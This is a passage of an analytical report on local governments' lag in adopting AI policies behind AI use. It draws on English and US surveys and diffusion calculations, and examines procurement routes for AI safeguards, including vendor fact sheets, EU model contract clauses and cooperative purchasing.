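However AI safeguards spread, they have to keep up with AI use. An employee can start using a chatbot in a few minutes, while a council that wants a policy has to find someone to write it, get legal advice and vote. A policy adopted three years after staff start using chatbots can't undo what they did in the meantime.

Surveys in England and the United States all show that AI use is more common than AI policies. The size of the gap depends heavily on what the surveyors counted.

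### Reading the lag from two curves

The adoption lag for a safeguard is the time between when a chosen share of local governments, such as 50%, use AI and when the same share have the safeguard. On a graph of both shares over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two curves at the chosen height.

People more often quote the vertical gap, such as "95% use AI and only 41% have a policy". Measuring it takes only one survey, but it can mislead. If both curves follow the S-shape from the simple diffusion model, with a steepness *b* of 1 per year, and safeguards run exactly two years behind AI use, the vertical gap is 38 percentage points when half of governments use AI. It grows to 46 points a year later and falls to 10 points three years after that, although the lag stays the same. A shrinking gap may therefore mean only that few governments are left to adopt AI.

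If safeguards also spread more slowly than AI did, the lag between adopting AI and adopting safeguards grows as more governments adopt. The last governments to adopt AI then go without safeguards for longest.

### Using AI, piloting it and exploring it

Calculating a lag requires knowing when governments started using AI, and surveys often leave this unclear. A council that is "exploring" AI may only have sent someone to a vendor's demonstration. One that is piloting a tool has given it to some staff or residents for a limited time and may drop it afterward. A council that is using AI has made it part of ordinary work.

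These stages call for different safeguards. A council that drafts a policy while it is still exploring AI is working in the right order, but it looks late in a survey that counts it as an AI council without a policy. A pilot needs some rules because real data goes into it. If the council then abandons the tool, there is no ongoing use for a permanent policy to cover.

England has the most useful data. The Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025) covers 104 English councils, a third of the 317 it asked. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, or kept their answers from a year earlier. Only 5% chose the lowest of five levels, "not currently using or exploring AI capabilities", so the association reported that 95% were using or exploring AI. But 52% chose the second-lowest level, for councils just starting with AI.

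Two other questions better indicate how many councils had gone beyond exploring AI. When the association asked the 99 councils that were using or exploring AI which types they had adopted, 11% chose none of them. When it asked what year they first deployed AI, 13% answered "other", and most of those explained that they hadn't deployed any. Subtracting the councils without AI on either measure leaves about 88 with AI in some kind of use, or 85% of respondents. The same subtraction lowers the early 2024 figure for using or exploring AI from 85% to between 69% and 76%, depending on the question used.

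Even these lower figures include pilots and tools that councils later gave up. One council said it no longer ran the chatbot it once had on its website. Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026), who mapped AI in London's 32 boroughs, raise the same question about which uses are experiments and which will last. They also note that uses differ greatly in size. Hillingdon's chatbot handles 40% of the borough's contact with residents, but in a tally of councils it counts the same as a note-taking tool that five social workers are trying out.

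Council surveys can also miss AI use. The Local Government Association defined AI use as adoption by the council in its operations or services. An employee's use of a personal ChatGPT account would probably not count, although that is how AI came to be used for Kingsland's ordinances.

### How far English policies lag

The association first ran its survey in February and March 2024, and those results are the baseline (Local Government Association, 2024). The table compares the two rounds.

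| | Early 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Councils in the results | 74 | 104 |
| Using or exploring AI | 85% | 95% |
| Have a specific AI policy | 28% | 41% |
| Use existing policies to manage AI risks | 65% | 49% |
| Have no AI usage policy for council devices | 38% | 28% |
| Require suppliers to declare their use of AI | 18% | 27% |
| Have an AI ethics board | 9% | 14% |

Specific AI policies spread quickly, gaining 13 points in about a year. To see when they might catch up, assume that they follow the logistic S-curve. On such a curve the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the share with a policy divided by the share without, rises by the same amount every year. It was ln(0.28/0.72), or −0.94, in early 2024 and ln(0.41/0.59), or −0.36, in early 2025, a rise of 0.58. At 85% it would be 1.73. The time from the second survey until policies reach 85% is therefore

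$$\frac{1.73-(-0.36)}{0.58}\approx 3.6\ \text{years}$$

which means autumn 2028. The share of councils using or exploring AI was already 85% in early 2024, so the lag at that height would be about four and a half years. If one leaves out the councils that were only exploring, AI reached 85% in early 2025 and the lag is a year shorter.

The lag was much shorter at lower levels. Councils told the association when they first deployed AI, so their answers can be used to estimate AI use in earlier years. Nearly two-thirds of the AI-using councils in the 2025 results had started in 2023 or 2024, just after ChatGPT appeared. The next table assumes councils' first deployments were spread evenly through each year.

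| Share of councils | AI deployed | Specific AI policy | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | About January 2023 | Early 2024 | About 14 months |
| 41% | About September 2023 | Early 2025 | About 16 months |
| 85% | Early 2025 | Autumn 2028, if the projection holds | About 3.6 years |

So far, English policies have lagged AI use by a little over a year. The long lag is a forecast about the councils that have yet to act. It could easily be wrong, because many different curves fit two data points and a logistic curve assumes that every council will eventually adopt a policy.

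The second data point also includes old answers. Of the 74 councils in the first round, about 43 updated their answers. The association carried over the other 31 responses unchanged and added 30 new councils, so nearly a third of the "2025" answers describe early 2024. If 28% of those 31 councils had a policy, as in the first round overall, then about 47% of the 73 councils with fresh answers had one. At that rate of growth, policies would reach 85% in about 2.3 years instead of 3.6. But the new councils may have joined because they were keen on AI, in which case some of the apparent growth comes from a change in who answered.

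The samples are small, and councils chose whether to take part. Even if the association had picked councils at random, the figures of 28% and 41% could each be off by eight or nine percentage points. The association suggested in 2024 that councils without AI may have preferred not to take part. Only 24% of district councils, which are mostly small, are in the 2025 results, compared with 47% of metropolitan districts. Both AI use and AI policies are probably less common across England than in these samples.

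The answer also depends on what counts as a policy. In early 2025, 28% of councils said they had no AI usage policy for council devices, so roughly 72% had some position, even if it was simply that staff could use AI. Under the same calculation, this looser measure reaches 85% in late 2026. The choice of definition therefore changes the projected date by almost two years, but AI use is ahead in every version of the calculation.

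A third survey would help test the projection that about 55% of councils would have policies by early 2026. But *AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026), a University of Birmingham stocktake published in April 2026, still relied on the first two rounds.

Other British counts are lower. The MJ, a magazine for council managers, reported that more than three-quarters of UK councils had no policy on using AI at work, citing freedom of information data obtained by the software company WalkMe. More than a third let employees use AI anyway. This fits the association's 28% if the two counts date from about the same time. WalkMe sells help with adopting software, so it had a reason to publicize a gap, but councils are legally required to answer such requests, so its sample depends less on their enthusiasm.

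Worthy and colleagues found that 11 of London's 32 boroughs had published an AI strategy, charter or similar document by July 2026. Others may have internal policies they haven't published. London's own technology office recommends having an oversight board, but only four boroughs had one and three more were setting one up. Worthy and colleagues regard London as a place where safeguards are more likely than elsewhere, because its boroughs have used algorithms for years and have local media and universities nearby to scrutinize them.

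### American surveys of different governments

The American figures come from separate surveys with different respondents and questions. ICMA, an association of city and county managers, ran the largest (*Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*). Tyler Technologies, which sells software to governments, ran a much smaller one, which its employee Grace describes in *AI at the Local Level* (2026). New York's association of counties surveyed county employees (*New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey*, 2026). The University of Pittsburgh's cyber policy institute and a training nonprofit surveyed small Pennsylvania municipalities (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, 2026).

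| Survey | Who answered | When | AI use | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMA | 635 local governments, mostly through their chief administrators | April–May 2024 | 49% reported at least one use | 9% had an "organization-wide policy or strategy" |
| Grace | 54 municipal officials | Published March 2026 | 44% were "experimenting with" generative AI tools | 33% had a "defined AI policy or governance framework" |
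| NYSAC | 299 employees in 29 counties | December 2025–January 2026 | 63% of employees used a generative AI tool | 18 counties had AI policies |
| Silva and colleagues | 35 people, mostly senior staff | Published July 2026 | Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly | Most had no generative AI policy |

Policies have very likely spread since 2024, but comparing the first two rows, 9% and then 33% two years later, can't show by how much. The 33% is 18 people. Tyler presumably reached many of them through its own business, and a city that buys modern software is more likely than most to have thought about AI. Tyler also counted any "governance framework", which is a looser test than a policy for the whole organization. ICMA's sample, by contrast, leaned toward small places, with 41% of respondents from communities of 5,000 to 24,999 people.

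Two organizations produced the figures, but readers may attribute both to ICMA because its website carries an article on the Tyler survey, labeled as sponsored content.

The ICMA survey is the best evidence of how little American local governments had done by early 2024. Of the 619 that answered the question, 69% had taken none of the listed steps, such as adopting a policy, training staff or appointing someone to guide AI use. About 10% had appointed someone. Two-thirds said that AI was a low priority or no priority at all. The survey shows a vertical gap of about 40 points between use and policies, but because it was done only once, it can't be used to measure the lag between them.

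Old figures also circulate as if they were new. In May 2026, Jordan wrote for the National League of Cities that "just nine percent of local governments report having formal AI policies" and that 10% had assigned staff to AI. Both figures match ICMA's results from two years earlier, but the article doesn't date them. It also repeats that 38% of local technology leaders consider their organizations unprepared for AI, a figure already published in American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?*. If American policies had spread since spring 2024 at the same rate as the English ones, the 9% would have grown to about 24% by the time of Jordan's article. Comparing an old policy figure with a new figure for AI use makes the lag look longer than it is.

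The New York survey has a different problem. Its 63% is a share of employees and its 18 is a number of counties, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The survey is more informative about whether policies reach the people they cover. NYSAC found that only a fraction of the counties with policies had trained staff. It also reported that 63% of respondents handled confidential data, and that 57% of those used generative AI tools "without clear guardrails". That is about 36% of all respondents, in a group of counties where policies were fairly common.

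Estimates of how many public employees use AI vary just as widely. MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed 2,000 state and local employees and found that 46% used AI tools at work. An article on ICMA's website summarizes the survey and gives a figure of 17% for daily use, but it is unclear whether that means 17% of AI users or of all respondents. Coates' Canons cites another survey of American public sector workers that found 72% used AI. More than a third of its respondents were unsure whether their organization had a formal AI policy. A government could therefore adopt a policy and count as having caught up while many of its employees didn't know the policy existed.

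### Why small governments trail

Pennsylvania has 2,555 municipalities, and nearly 90% of them have fewer than 10,000 residents. In many of these places, a few employees handle everything from purchasing to payroll. Most respondents to the survey by Silva and colleagues work in somewhat larger townships and boroughs, with 5,000 to 20,000 residents. They were also few and volunteered to take part, so their answers are detailed but may not represent the state's municipalities as a whole.

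More than half of respondents said their workplace had introduced a tool such as Microsoft Copilot, and more than a quarter used personal, free accounts for work. Hardly anyone reported that their leaders opposed AI. About a fifth said their leaders actively encouraged it, and another quarter said their leaders were supportive. The largest group, about two-fifths, described their leaders' position as neutral or unclear.

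A neutral leadership is enough to let AI in. Suppose that a town has 20 office workers and that each has a 10% chance of trying a chatbot for work in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

Local government staff can start using AI tools without anyone in charge doing anything, and a free account also avoids purchasing review. A policy, however, needs a decision and someone with the time to prepare it. In *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki concluded from a survey of 52 New York municipal leaders, many in rural towns and villages, that many municipalities already use consumer AI tools.

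Half of the Pennsylvania respondents named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible AI use, ahead of budgets at 38%. Larger governments report the same problem. In Tyler's survey, 63% of city officials cited limited expertise or staffing, and in the 2025 English survey 56% of councils cited a lack of staff capabilities. Coates' Canons recommends that a lawyer and a technology manager both help draft an AI policy, and suggests starting with an inventory of how each department already uses AI. A large city can usually spare both people for a few weeks, but a borough with six employees may have neither on its staff.

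AI itself offers only limited help with writing AI policies. Coates' Canons describes asking ChatGPT to write one for a North Carolina local government. The draft had 28 sections, many of them redundant, and it labeled some uses risky and banned others without the government having made those decisions. Someone with expertise would still have needed to cut it down.

Small governments seem to know what help they want. More than half of the Pennsylvania respondents without a policy said that one would be valuable. Respondents said the most useful support would be basic training and examples of how similar governments in their region were using AI. They ranked written guidance well below learning directly from peers. Silva and colleagues conclude that local governments want to talk to each other about "what worked, what didn't, and why".

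This sounds like a request for what diffusion researchers call learning. It could also lead to emulation, which was stronger among the smaller cities in the smoking study. Either way, if most small governments have no AI policy, staff who meet will have plenty of examples of AI use to share but very few of safeguards. Peer learning might then speed up the use of AI more than it speeds up the rules, a difficulty that Silva and colleagues don't discuss.

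In surveys of English councils, the share that said they would find a set of local government use cases helpful rose slightly in the year to 2025, to 96%, while the share that wanted a framework for identifying AI risks and choosing suitable governance fell from 85% to 66%. The drop may mean that councils are less interested in safeguards than in using AI, or that some no longer wanted a framework because they had already written a policy.

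English councils also want more practical help than they are getting. In April 2026 the ministry responsible for local government held drop-in sessions and heard from 60 councils. According to MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026), the councils said there were no clear minimum expectations for all councils, and that the guidance was fragmented and too high-level for everyday decisions. They asked for usable tools and chances to learn from peers. The ministry is now paying the Local Government Association to help produce a standard assessment form that councils can use for any AI tool. It also planned workshops for August and September 2026 to design an AI policy template. By then, according to the association's surveys, the great majority of responding councils had been using AI for more than a year.

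Small councils don't necessarily lag far behind larger ones. *AI Readiness of UK Local Authorities 2025* (Blaha, Shorr and colleagues, 2025) scored 208 councils on their data, AI capabilities and attitudes toward AI, working mainly from public documents. Readiness rose strongly with population, and small district councils often lagged. But several smaller councils did much better than their size would suggest, and some well-resourced ones did worse than expected. Blaha and colleagues attribute these differences to leadership, governance, digital strategy and skill with data. Their method may underrate small councils that do sensible things without writing them up.

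### How many rules office use needs

A lag in adopting safeguards does harm only if the missing safeguards would have changed something, and much of local governments' AI use is routine. Fenning reviewed 101 published case studies and interviewed 35 people. The most common uses were tasks like note-taking, transcription and translation, where the output is usually good enough and staff can easily check it. In ICMA's 2024 survey, the most common use was in water and wastewater, a category that includes smart meters and automatic leak detection, which an office policy on chatbots would not affect.

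Some rules may also take more effort than they are worth. Coates' Canons questions policies that make employees disclose every use of generative AI. It is unclear what an employee should report after using a chatbot for a first draft and then rewriting most of it. Local governments don't generally ask staff to label work done with other software.

Existing rules cover some of the remaining risks. Half of the English councils in the 2025 survey were managing AI through policies on other subjects, such as data protection. An employee who pastes a resident's medical records into a public chatbot has probably broken a confidentiality rule, even if the council has no AI policy.

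This is a good argument against elaborate rules, but it assumes that employees check what AI produces and know what not to put into it, and many don't. ICMA reports that in one survey of local government employees, 28% said AI results were rarely or never reviewed. In the KPMG and University of Melbourne survey of employees in general, which Coates' Canons cites, 48% had uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools, and 59% had used AI at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it. Employees evidently need more than a general confidentiality policy to know whether they can give a document to a chatbot.

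Routine tasks can have serious consequences, too. London's boroughs most commonly use AI in adult social care, where much of its use is taking notes and minutes. An error in a social worker's notes could affect the care a person receives. Councils also told the ministry that discussions of AI ethics usually cover only data protection and statutory duties, and leave out how AI changes the way staff work and behave.

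Office use of AI therefore seems to need a few short rules early on. Employees should know which accounts they may use, what information they must not enter, and that they have to check the result. Barnsley, in northern England, requires human review of everything AI generates and adds stricter rules for high-risk settings such as children's social care. Buckinghamshire set up an AI board before it introduced Copilot, so its adoption lag for that tool was negative. Fenning describes both as examples of councils putting governance in place, and neither had to wait for a national template.

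A lack of policies may also slow harmless AI use. In ICMA's survey, 41% of respondents named the lack of organizational policies as one of the most urgent barriers to adopting AI, and 35% of English councils in 2025 listed insufficient governance among their biggest barriers. Without a policy, a cautious employee may wait for permission while a less cautious one opens a free account. Where that happens, a short policy could increase AI use and make it safer.

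The lag matters more for systems that make predictions about people, but the surveys provide the least information about these. About 20 councils in the 2025 English results had adopted predictive AI. Some used it to forecast budgets or detect cyberattacks, while others were trying to identify people at risk of homelessness or children who might enter residential care. About 15 councils had an AI ethics board, but the published percentages don't show whether those councils were also using predictive AI.

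## Can purchasing rules carry safeguards from city to city?

A small government with nobody to write an AI policy can still get a safeguard by buying software that has one built in or written into the contract. A vendor that agrees to a safeguard for one city may also extend it to its other government customers. But purchasing can just as easily spread contracts with no AI terms.

### The five stages of a purchase

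A city can add an AI requirement at any stage of a full competitive purchase.

| Stage | What normally happens | Where an AI requirement can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A department decides what it wants | Staff rate the risk and ask whether the job needs AI |
| Solicitation | The city publishes a request for proposals, and vendors send bids | Vendors must answer questions about training data, testing and bias |
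| Scoring | A panel gives each bid points for price, experience and other criteria | The panel gives points for safeguards or rejects bids that lack them |
| Contract | Lawyers settle the price, the duration and each side's duties | The vendor accepts duties such as reporting errors or allowing audits |
| Renewal | The city extends the contract or looks for another vendor | The vendor must show how well the system has worked |

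San José reviews AI purchases from the first stage, according to *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026). A department submits its request, and the city's Digital Privacy Office rates the risk. Low-risk systems proceed without further review. For a high-risk system, the office carries out an impact assessment and the vendor must complete the AI FactSheet. The cybersecurity and privacy teams review both, and testing and monitoring follow.

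A written bid contains only the vendor's claims. Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, advises buyers to ask for real-world data and to require a paid pilot before full use. Without a pilot, a city may commit to a system it hasn't tested. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign a contract before they could get past a vendor's paywall and use the system, and several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

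At the scoring stage, a requirement worth too few points can fail to change which bid wins. Suppose a panel awards 1,000 points, 400 of them for price and 50 for AI safeguards. The cheapest bid gets all 400 price points, and the others get proportionally fewer. One vendor bids $100,000 with no safeguards and scores 400 on these two criteria. Another bids $115,000 with excellent safeguards and scores 348 plus 50, or 398. If the bids are otherwise equal, the city buys the system without safeguards. It could avoid this by making the safeguards a condition of bidding, though it might then get no bids. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* similarly warns that, at the next stage, unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

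A city that forgets to ask for safeguards in an AI contract may have to wait years for another chance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, collected more than 600 state AI contracts, and Kim and Kesari calculate that the contracts lasted seven years on average. Kim and Kesari recommend a rule of "no test, no renewal" and shorter contracts.

Even a new contract doesn't guarantee better terms. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan state system wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud. The state later replaced it under a ten-year contract projected to cost $78 million. Kim and Kesari report that neither contract had meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits. Since Michigan didn't apply the lessons of its own disaster to its next contract, its neighbors may not apply them either.

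### Why one concession could reach every customer

*How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) makes the optimistic case for purchasing rules. It argues that technology companies can't sell different products to different jurisdictions, and that state and local agencies are too large a group of customers to ignore. Companies and governments therefore both have reason to want common standards, and standards set in California could become national ones in practice. Doty is the San José analyst who annotated the GovAI Coalition's policy template.

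This argument works better for some concessions than for others. If a vendor adds a switch that turns off an AI feature, every customer can get it in the next update. If the vendor pays for a bias test and publishes the results, any city can read them. But a promise to cover a city's costs when somebody sues over bias protects only the city whose contract contains it, even if other cities buy the same software.

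Cities also have to be willing to walk away. Let *n* be the number of cities that ask for a change, *w* the share of them that would refuse to buy without it, *m* the vendor's profit from each city, and *K* the one-time cost of the change. A vendor that cares only about profit will agree if

$$n\,w\,m > K$$

Suppose an independent test costs $120,000 and a vendor earns $10,000 in profit from each city. If 100 cities ask for the test but only 10 would refuse to buy without it, the vendor would lose $100,000 by not testing, so it skips the test. If 15 would refuse, it would lose $150,000, so it pays for the test, and cities that never asked for it benefit too. A count of local policies would miss those cities because they gained the safeguard without adopting a policy. Each city also has a reason to rely on others to refuse, since it gets the test either way.

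### What purchasing staff can see and refuse

Five of the seven cities where Johnson and colleagues interviewed staff could not build their own AI, so they depended on vendors.

The cities differed in who had to approve a purchase. In one, any employee who wanted new software had to open a ticket with the technology department. In another, the police and schools could buy technology without consulting the city's technology department. In the three cities with a separate AI review, specialists typically assessed a system's risks from a form or ticket. Some cities sorted systems by risk so that they could approve the harmless ones quickly, and one required usage rules, public reporting and regular monitoring for the rest.

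One city had built its AI review into its existing online purchasing system, and an analyst there was fairly confident of catching any AI that came through. Such centralization was uncommon. One employee believed their city had never bought AI, while colleagues said it had.

Cheap and free tools often don't go through the full purchasing process, but price is a particularly poor guide to the risk of AI. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor.

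Staff also described weak bargaining power, even in purchases they did review. Vendors refused to tell them whether training data included copyrighted material, whether the vendor would train its models on city data, or how accuracy varied between demographic groups. In a similar example from Polsky and Doty, a translation vendor called its accuracy figure proprietary, although the agency needed it to compare bids.

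Some vendors cooperated. One explained where its autonomous drones performed poorly, and the city wrote its usage policy to keep them out of those settings. But Johnson and colleagues heard many more stories of vendors that withheld basic information or refused to change their terms.

Staff felt able to refuse a purchase when their own city had given them the authority. One technology leader, identified by the pseudonym Rebecca, worked in a city where council policy required AI reviews. She turned down a purchase when the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Similar purchases often went ahead when reviewers lacked the authority to refuse them. In the vendor's calculation above, *w* rises when a council gives its reviewers a veto, but not when it only adds questions to a form.

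Most of the cities planned to use only selected items from the GovAI Coalition's templates. This makes sense for each city, but it weakens the case for a common standard, because a vendor can't satisfy 100 slightly different sets of demands with one change.

The interviews also helped spread safeguards. Johnson and colleagues shared educational materials with the employees afterward, and these conversations often prompted cities to join networks or revise their purchasing practices.

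### What vendors write on the AI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is the closest thing American cities have to one set of questions for every AI vendor. It covers what a system is for, what data trained it, how the vendor tested it, what biases it shows, and when it performs badly. A second part, on managing harm, includes a question on whether anyone has studied the system's bias or accuracy, and whether the agency can read the study.

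In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined how vendors answer these questions. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and analyzed 39 forms completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored each form from 1 to 3 on four topics, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, so a bad product could score well if its vendor described it frankly.

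Vendors did best at explaining their products' intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score. The table shows what vendors disclosed about training data and performance, with an example of each score.

| Score | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1: little or nothing useful | 22 forms. An object-detection vendor cited datasets "collected with proprietary methods" | 21 forms gave no results. One claimed "high accuracy" in internal tests |
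| 2: some information, few specifics | 10 forms. A chatbot vendor trained its system on government customers' public web pages | The remaining forms. One chatbot scored 79.5% against a target of 90%, with no method given |
| 3: specific information | 7 forms. A writing assistant's vendor trained on a random sample of text from free personal accounts | No forms |

Of the 21 forms without performance results, 18 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number. The form's wording may make it easy to leave the results out, because one box contains three questions: which metrics the vendor uses, how well the system does on them, and how a customer can monitor it. A vendor can answer only the first and still seem to have filled in the box.

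The numbers that vendors did give were hard to use. No vendor reported a test on a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products. The chatbot's vendor reported 79.5% "precision", by which it meant the share of answers that were correct and addressed the question. Statisticians use the word for the share of a system's positive findings that are right. Open Contracting Partnership's *14 evaluation tips* notes that non-experts also confuse precision with accuracy, and recommends asking a technical expert what the metrics mean. Another vendor reported that staff spent 70% to 90% less time writing reports, which doesn't measure whether the reports were right.

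The interviews suggest several reasons for these gaps. Public records laws may let anyone request what a vendor tells a city, and one vendor feared that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe its methods because they were its advantage over rivals. Many vendors build on another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and don't know what data trained it. Vendors also treat the form as advertising, since the Coalition publishes many completed forms in a searchable registry. Some buyers are happy with that, such as a finance specialist in a small city who wanted to know how a product solved the problem and didn't care about the programming.

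These reasons weaken the case for a single form. If a vendor completes one form for all its customers, and its competitors can read it, the form will contain only what the vendor is willing to tell everyone. A city that wants more has to ask privately, and even then it may not be able to keep the answer confidential.

The writing assistant's answer also weakens Polsky and Doty's claim about uniform products. Its vendor trains on text from free personal accounts but not from business accounts, so the same software comes with different data terms. If a city negotiates good terms for its paid accounts, those terms don't protect an employee who uses a free one.

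Results may be worse among vendors in general, because everyone interviewed worked with the Coalition or with agencies evaluating AI, and the vendors had volunteered to disclose something. Kuehnert and colleagues also did the research in partnership with the Coalition's leaders, so they had good access to the Coalition but little independence from it.

Kuehnert and colleagues still defend the form as a way to start a conversation. When a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", a city can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. A privacy specialist in one city described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it, and then worked with the city to improve the system. The researchers advise the Coalition not to certify products based on the form alone. They expect cities will also need independent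 audits, pilots or tests of their own.

This is a reasonable defense of the form, but it gives up much of the speed that made purchasing rules attractive. A vendor can send the same document to a thousand cities in an afternoon, but each city needs someone who knows what to ask to have a useful conversation about it. The small governments that most need a ready-made safeguard are the least likely to have such a person.

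Kim and Kesari would make a fact sheet a condition of every state contract and renewal. This would get more fact sheets filled in, but Kuehnert and colleagues' results suggest that many would still contain little information. The requirement would probably work better if it specified a minimum answer, such as an error rate, the data behind it and the date of the test. Kim and Kesari's proposal partly does this by asking for bias results for each legally protected group.

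### Amsterdam's terms and the European model clauses

Unlike a voluntary form, a contract term binds the supplier. In late 2019 Amsterdam began turning general principles of trustworthy AI into contract terms for buying algorithms, according to NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*. *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* (Prinsen and Naves, 2023) describes terms that require technical transparency about the system itself, procedural transparency about how the supplier developed and applied it, and explainability of the reasons for its output. Other terms cover risk management, data quality, data ownership and audits.

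Amsterdam's lawyers had written the contract terms for Dutch law, so parts did not suit other countries. Naves, a lawyer in The Hague, presented a new version that kept Amsterdam's terms on audits, transparency and data ownership and added duties from the European Union's draft AI Act, such as human oversight and automatic logs. An expert community supported by the European Commission published this version in September 2023, making one city's contract terms a European template in under four years. The community updated the clauses in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems, a lighter one for other systems, and a commentary.

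The EU's model clauses copy duties from the AI Act into a contract, so that a council can require its supplier to do what the law will require of both of them. *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, a commentary by the procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells, describes this as "cascading" the obligations down to technology providers. The clauses have become more useful since the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027. A council that signs such a contract now can demand documentation and logs before they are legally required, but it would have to enforce the contract itself, with whatever lawyers and technical staff it has.

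Using the clauses also takes some skill. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is a working document without official status and that buyers are fully responsible for using it. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update "really minor" and complains that the commentary gives little help with fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract. A large city's lawyers could work out how to do this, but a village council would probably struggle.

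It is unclear how many cities use either set of terms. The clauses are voluntary, and published counts of contracts that include them are hard to find. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI*, an early draft of the city's terms, appears among the documents for a purchase on the Dutch government's tender website. This suggests some use, but it is weak evidence that the terms spread, since the buyer may have been Amsterdam itself.

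Buyers can choose from several other model contracts and clauses. The Open Contracting Partnership lists the European clauses alongside an Australian set, the GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement and others. Having a choice helps buyers find terms that fit, but it gives vendors several standards to meet.

### Buying through another government's contract

Cooperative purchasing, or piggybacking, could spread contract terms much faster than model clauses do. One government or purchasing organization seeks competing bids, and others then buy under its contract without seeking bids themselves.

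The best argument for cooperative purchasing is that experts could review a product once for everyone. If a proper review costs $40,000, 200 towns that each review the same product spend $8 million between them. A cooperative could hire better reviewers for a fraction of that, and it would have more bargaining power because it represents more customers. The shared review could establish how the product works and what the vendor must disclose, but towns would still need to assess their own uses, because the same chatbot is riskier in child welfare than in a library.

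Existing shared contracts seem to contain few AI safeguards. Kim and Kesari report that more than four in five of the state AI contracts in EPIC's data went through ValuePoint, a program run by the National Association of State Procurement Officials (NASPO), in which one state negotiates a contract that other governments can use. They also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, which led many of the NASPO agreements. Of these provisions, 77% were standard legal text, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. That works out to an average of nearly one transparency provision per contract and fewer than one provision on fairness and accountability for every two contracts.

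Sourcewell, a large cooperative based in Minnesota, for example, gives price 400 of the 1,000 points in its competitions, according to its *Solicitation Process* (2026). The other possible factors listed include a company's finances, marketing plan and ability to deliver, but not AI safeguards. Each agency remains responsible for its own due diligence. According to Thomson Reuters' *Cooperative purchasing*, agencies use the contracts free of charge, and suppliers pay Sourcewell a percentage when agencies buy through them. Sourcewell therefore earns more when agencies buy more, so it has little financial reason to add terms that would slow purchases.

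In 2026 Sourcewell held a competition specifically for AI, and by November it listed four winning suppliers. The call for proposals, *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence*, lists help with responsible-AI policies, audit mechanisms and bias controls among the services that companies may offer. A town can therefore buy advice on safeguards through the same contracts as the AI, but only if it knows to ask. AI platforms must be standalone products, so the competition excludes AI features inside ordinary office software. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that these features were among the hardest to control.

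Sourcewell is also making its contracts easier to use. Andrews (2026), in *New pilot helps cities procure AI cooperatively*, reports that an online marketplace launched in May lets agencies compare AI products by features, integrations and uses. A recommendation tool ranks suppliers by an agency's priorities, budget and timeline. The ranking could also consider whether a supplier had published test results, but Andrews mentions no such criterion.

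### Zoom and Microsoft in Sacramento

A shared contract can replace a city's own competitive bidding. The City of Sacramento's *[Cooperative Purchase Agreements] Fiscal Year (FY) 2026/27 for Citywide Information Technology* (2026), a proposal that went to the city council in June 2026, recommends up to $26,925,000 of technology purchases through 17 cooperative sources, "without separate competitive bidding by the City".

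One line is $55,000 for Zoom, whose AI notetaker led a city in Johnson and colleagues' study to stop paying for it. Sacramento's purchase would go through the five stages like this:

- **Need:** Technology staff ask each department what it expects to buy and add Zoom to the citywide list.
- **Solicitation and scoring:** Sacramento does neither, because the organizations behind the shared contracts have already held the competitions.
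- **Contract:** The city buys under a contract from NASPO ValuePoint, Sourcewell or OMNIA Partners, another cooperative.
- **Renewal:** If the shared contract expires, staff can switch to its successor from the same organization after a legal review.

The council would vote on all this at once, and Zoom is about 0.2% of the total. The three-page staff report covers cost, staff time and environmental review, but it doesn't mention AI. A council member who read only the report would have had no reason to ask about the notetaker. Buying Zoom this way is ordinary, and Sacramento may check AI features in some other way.

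The Microsoft purchase is larger, at $2.1 million. Sacramento would buy the software under agreements held by Riverside County. The reference number on one agreement suggests that the county asked for quotes in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. If so, the county could not have asked about a chatbot in Microsoft's office programs. A city that relies on the county's bidding process gets the county's prices, but it also inherits any gaps in what the county asked.

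The same arrangement could deliver a safeguard quickly. The proposal lets staff accept any addendum that comes with a successor contract. If NASPO added good AI terms when it replaced an expiring contract, Sacramento could adopt them without another council vote, and so could other governments that buy the same way. But Sacramento can buy Zoom through any of three cooperatives, and a vendor that disliked NASPO's new terms could offer the city a better price through one of the others. The terms would be much harder to avoid if all three cooperatives adopted them.

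## Do registers and audit laws work once adopted?

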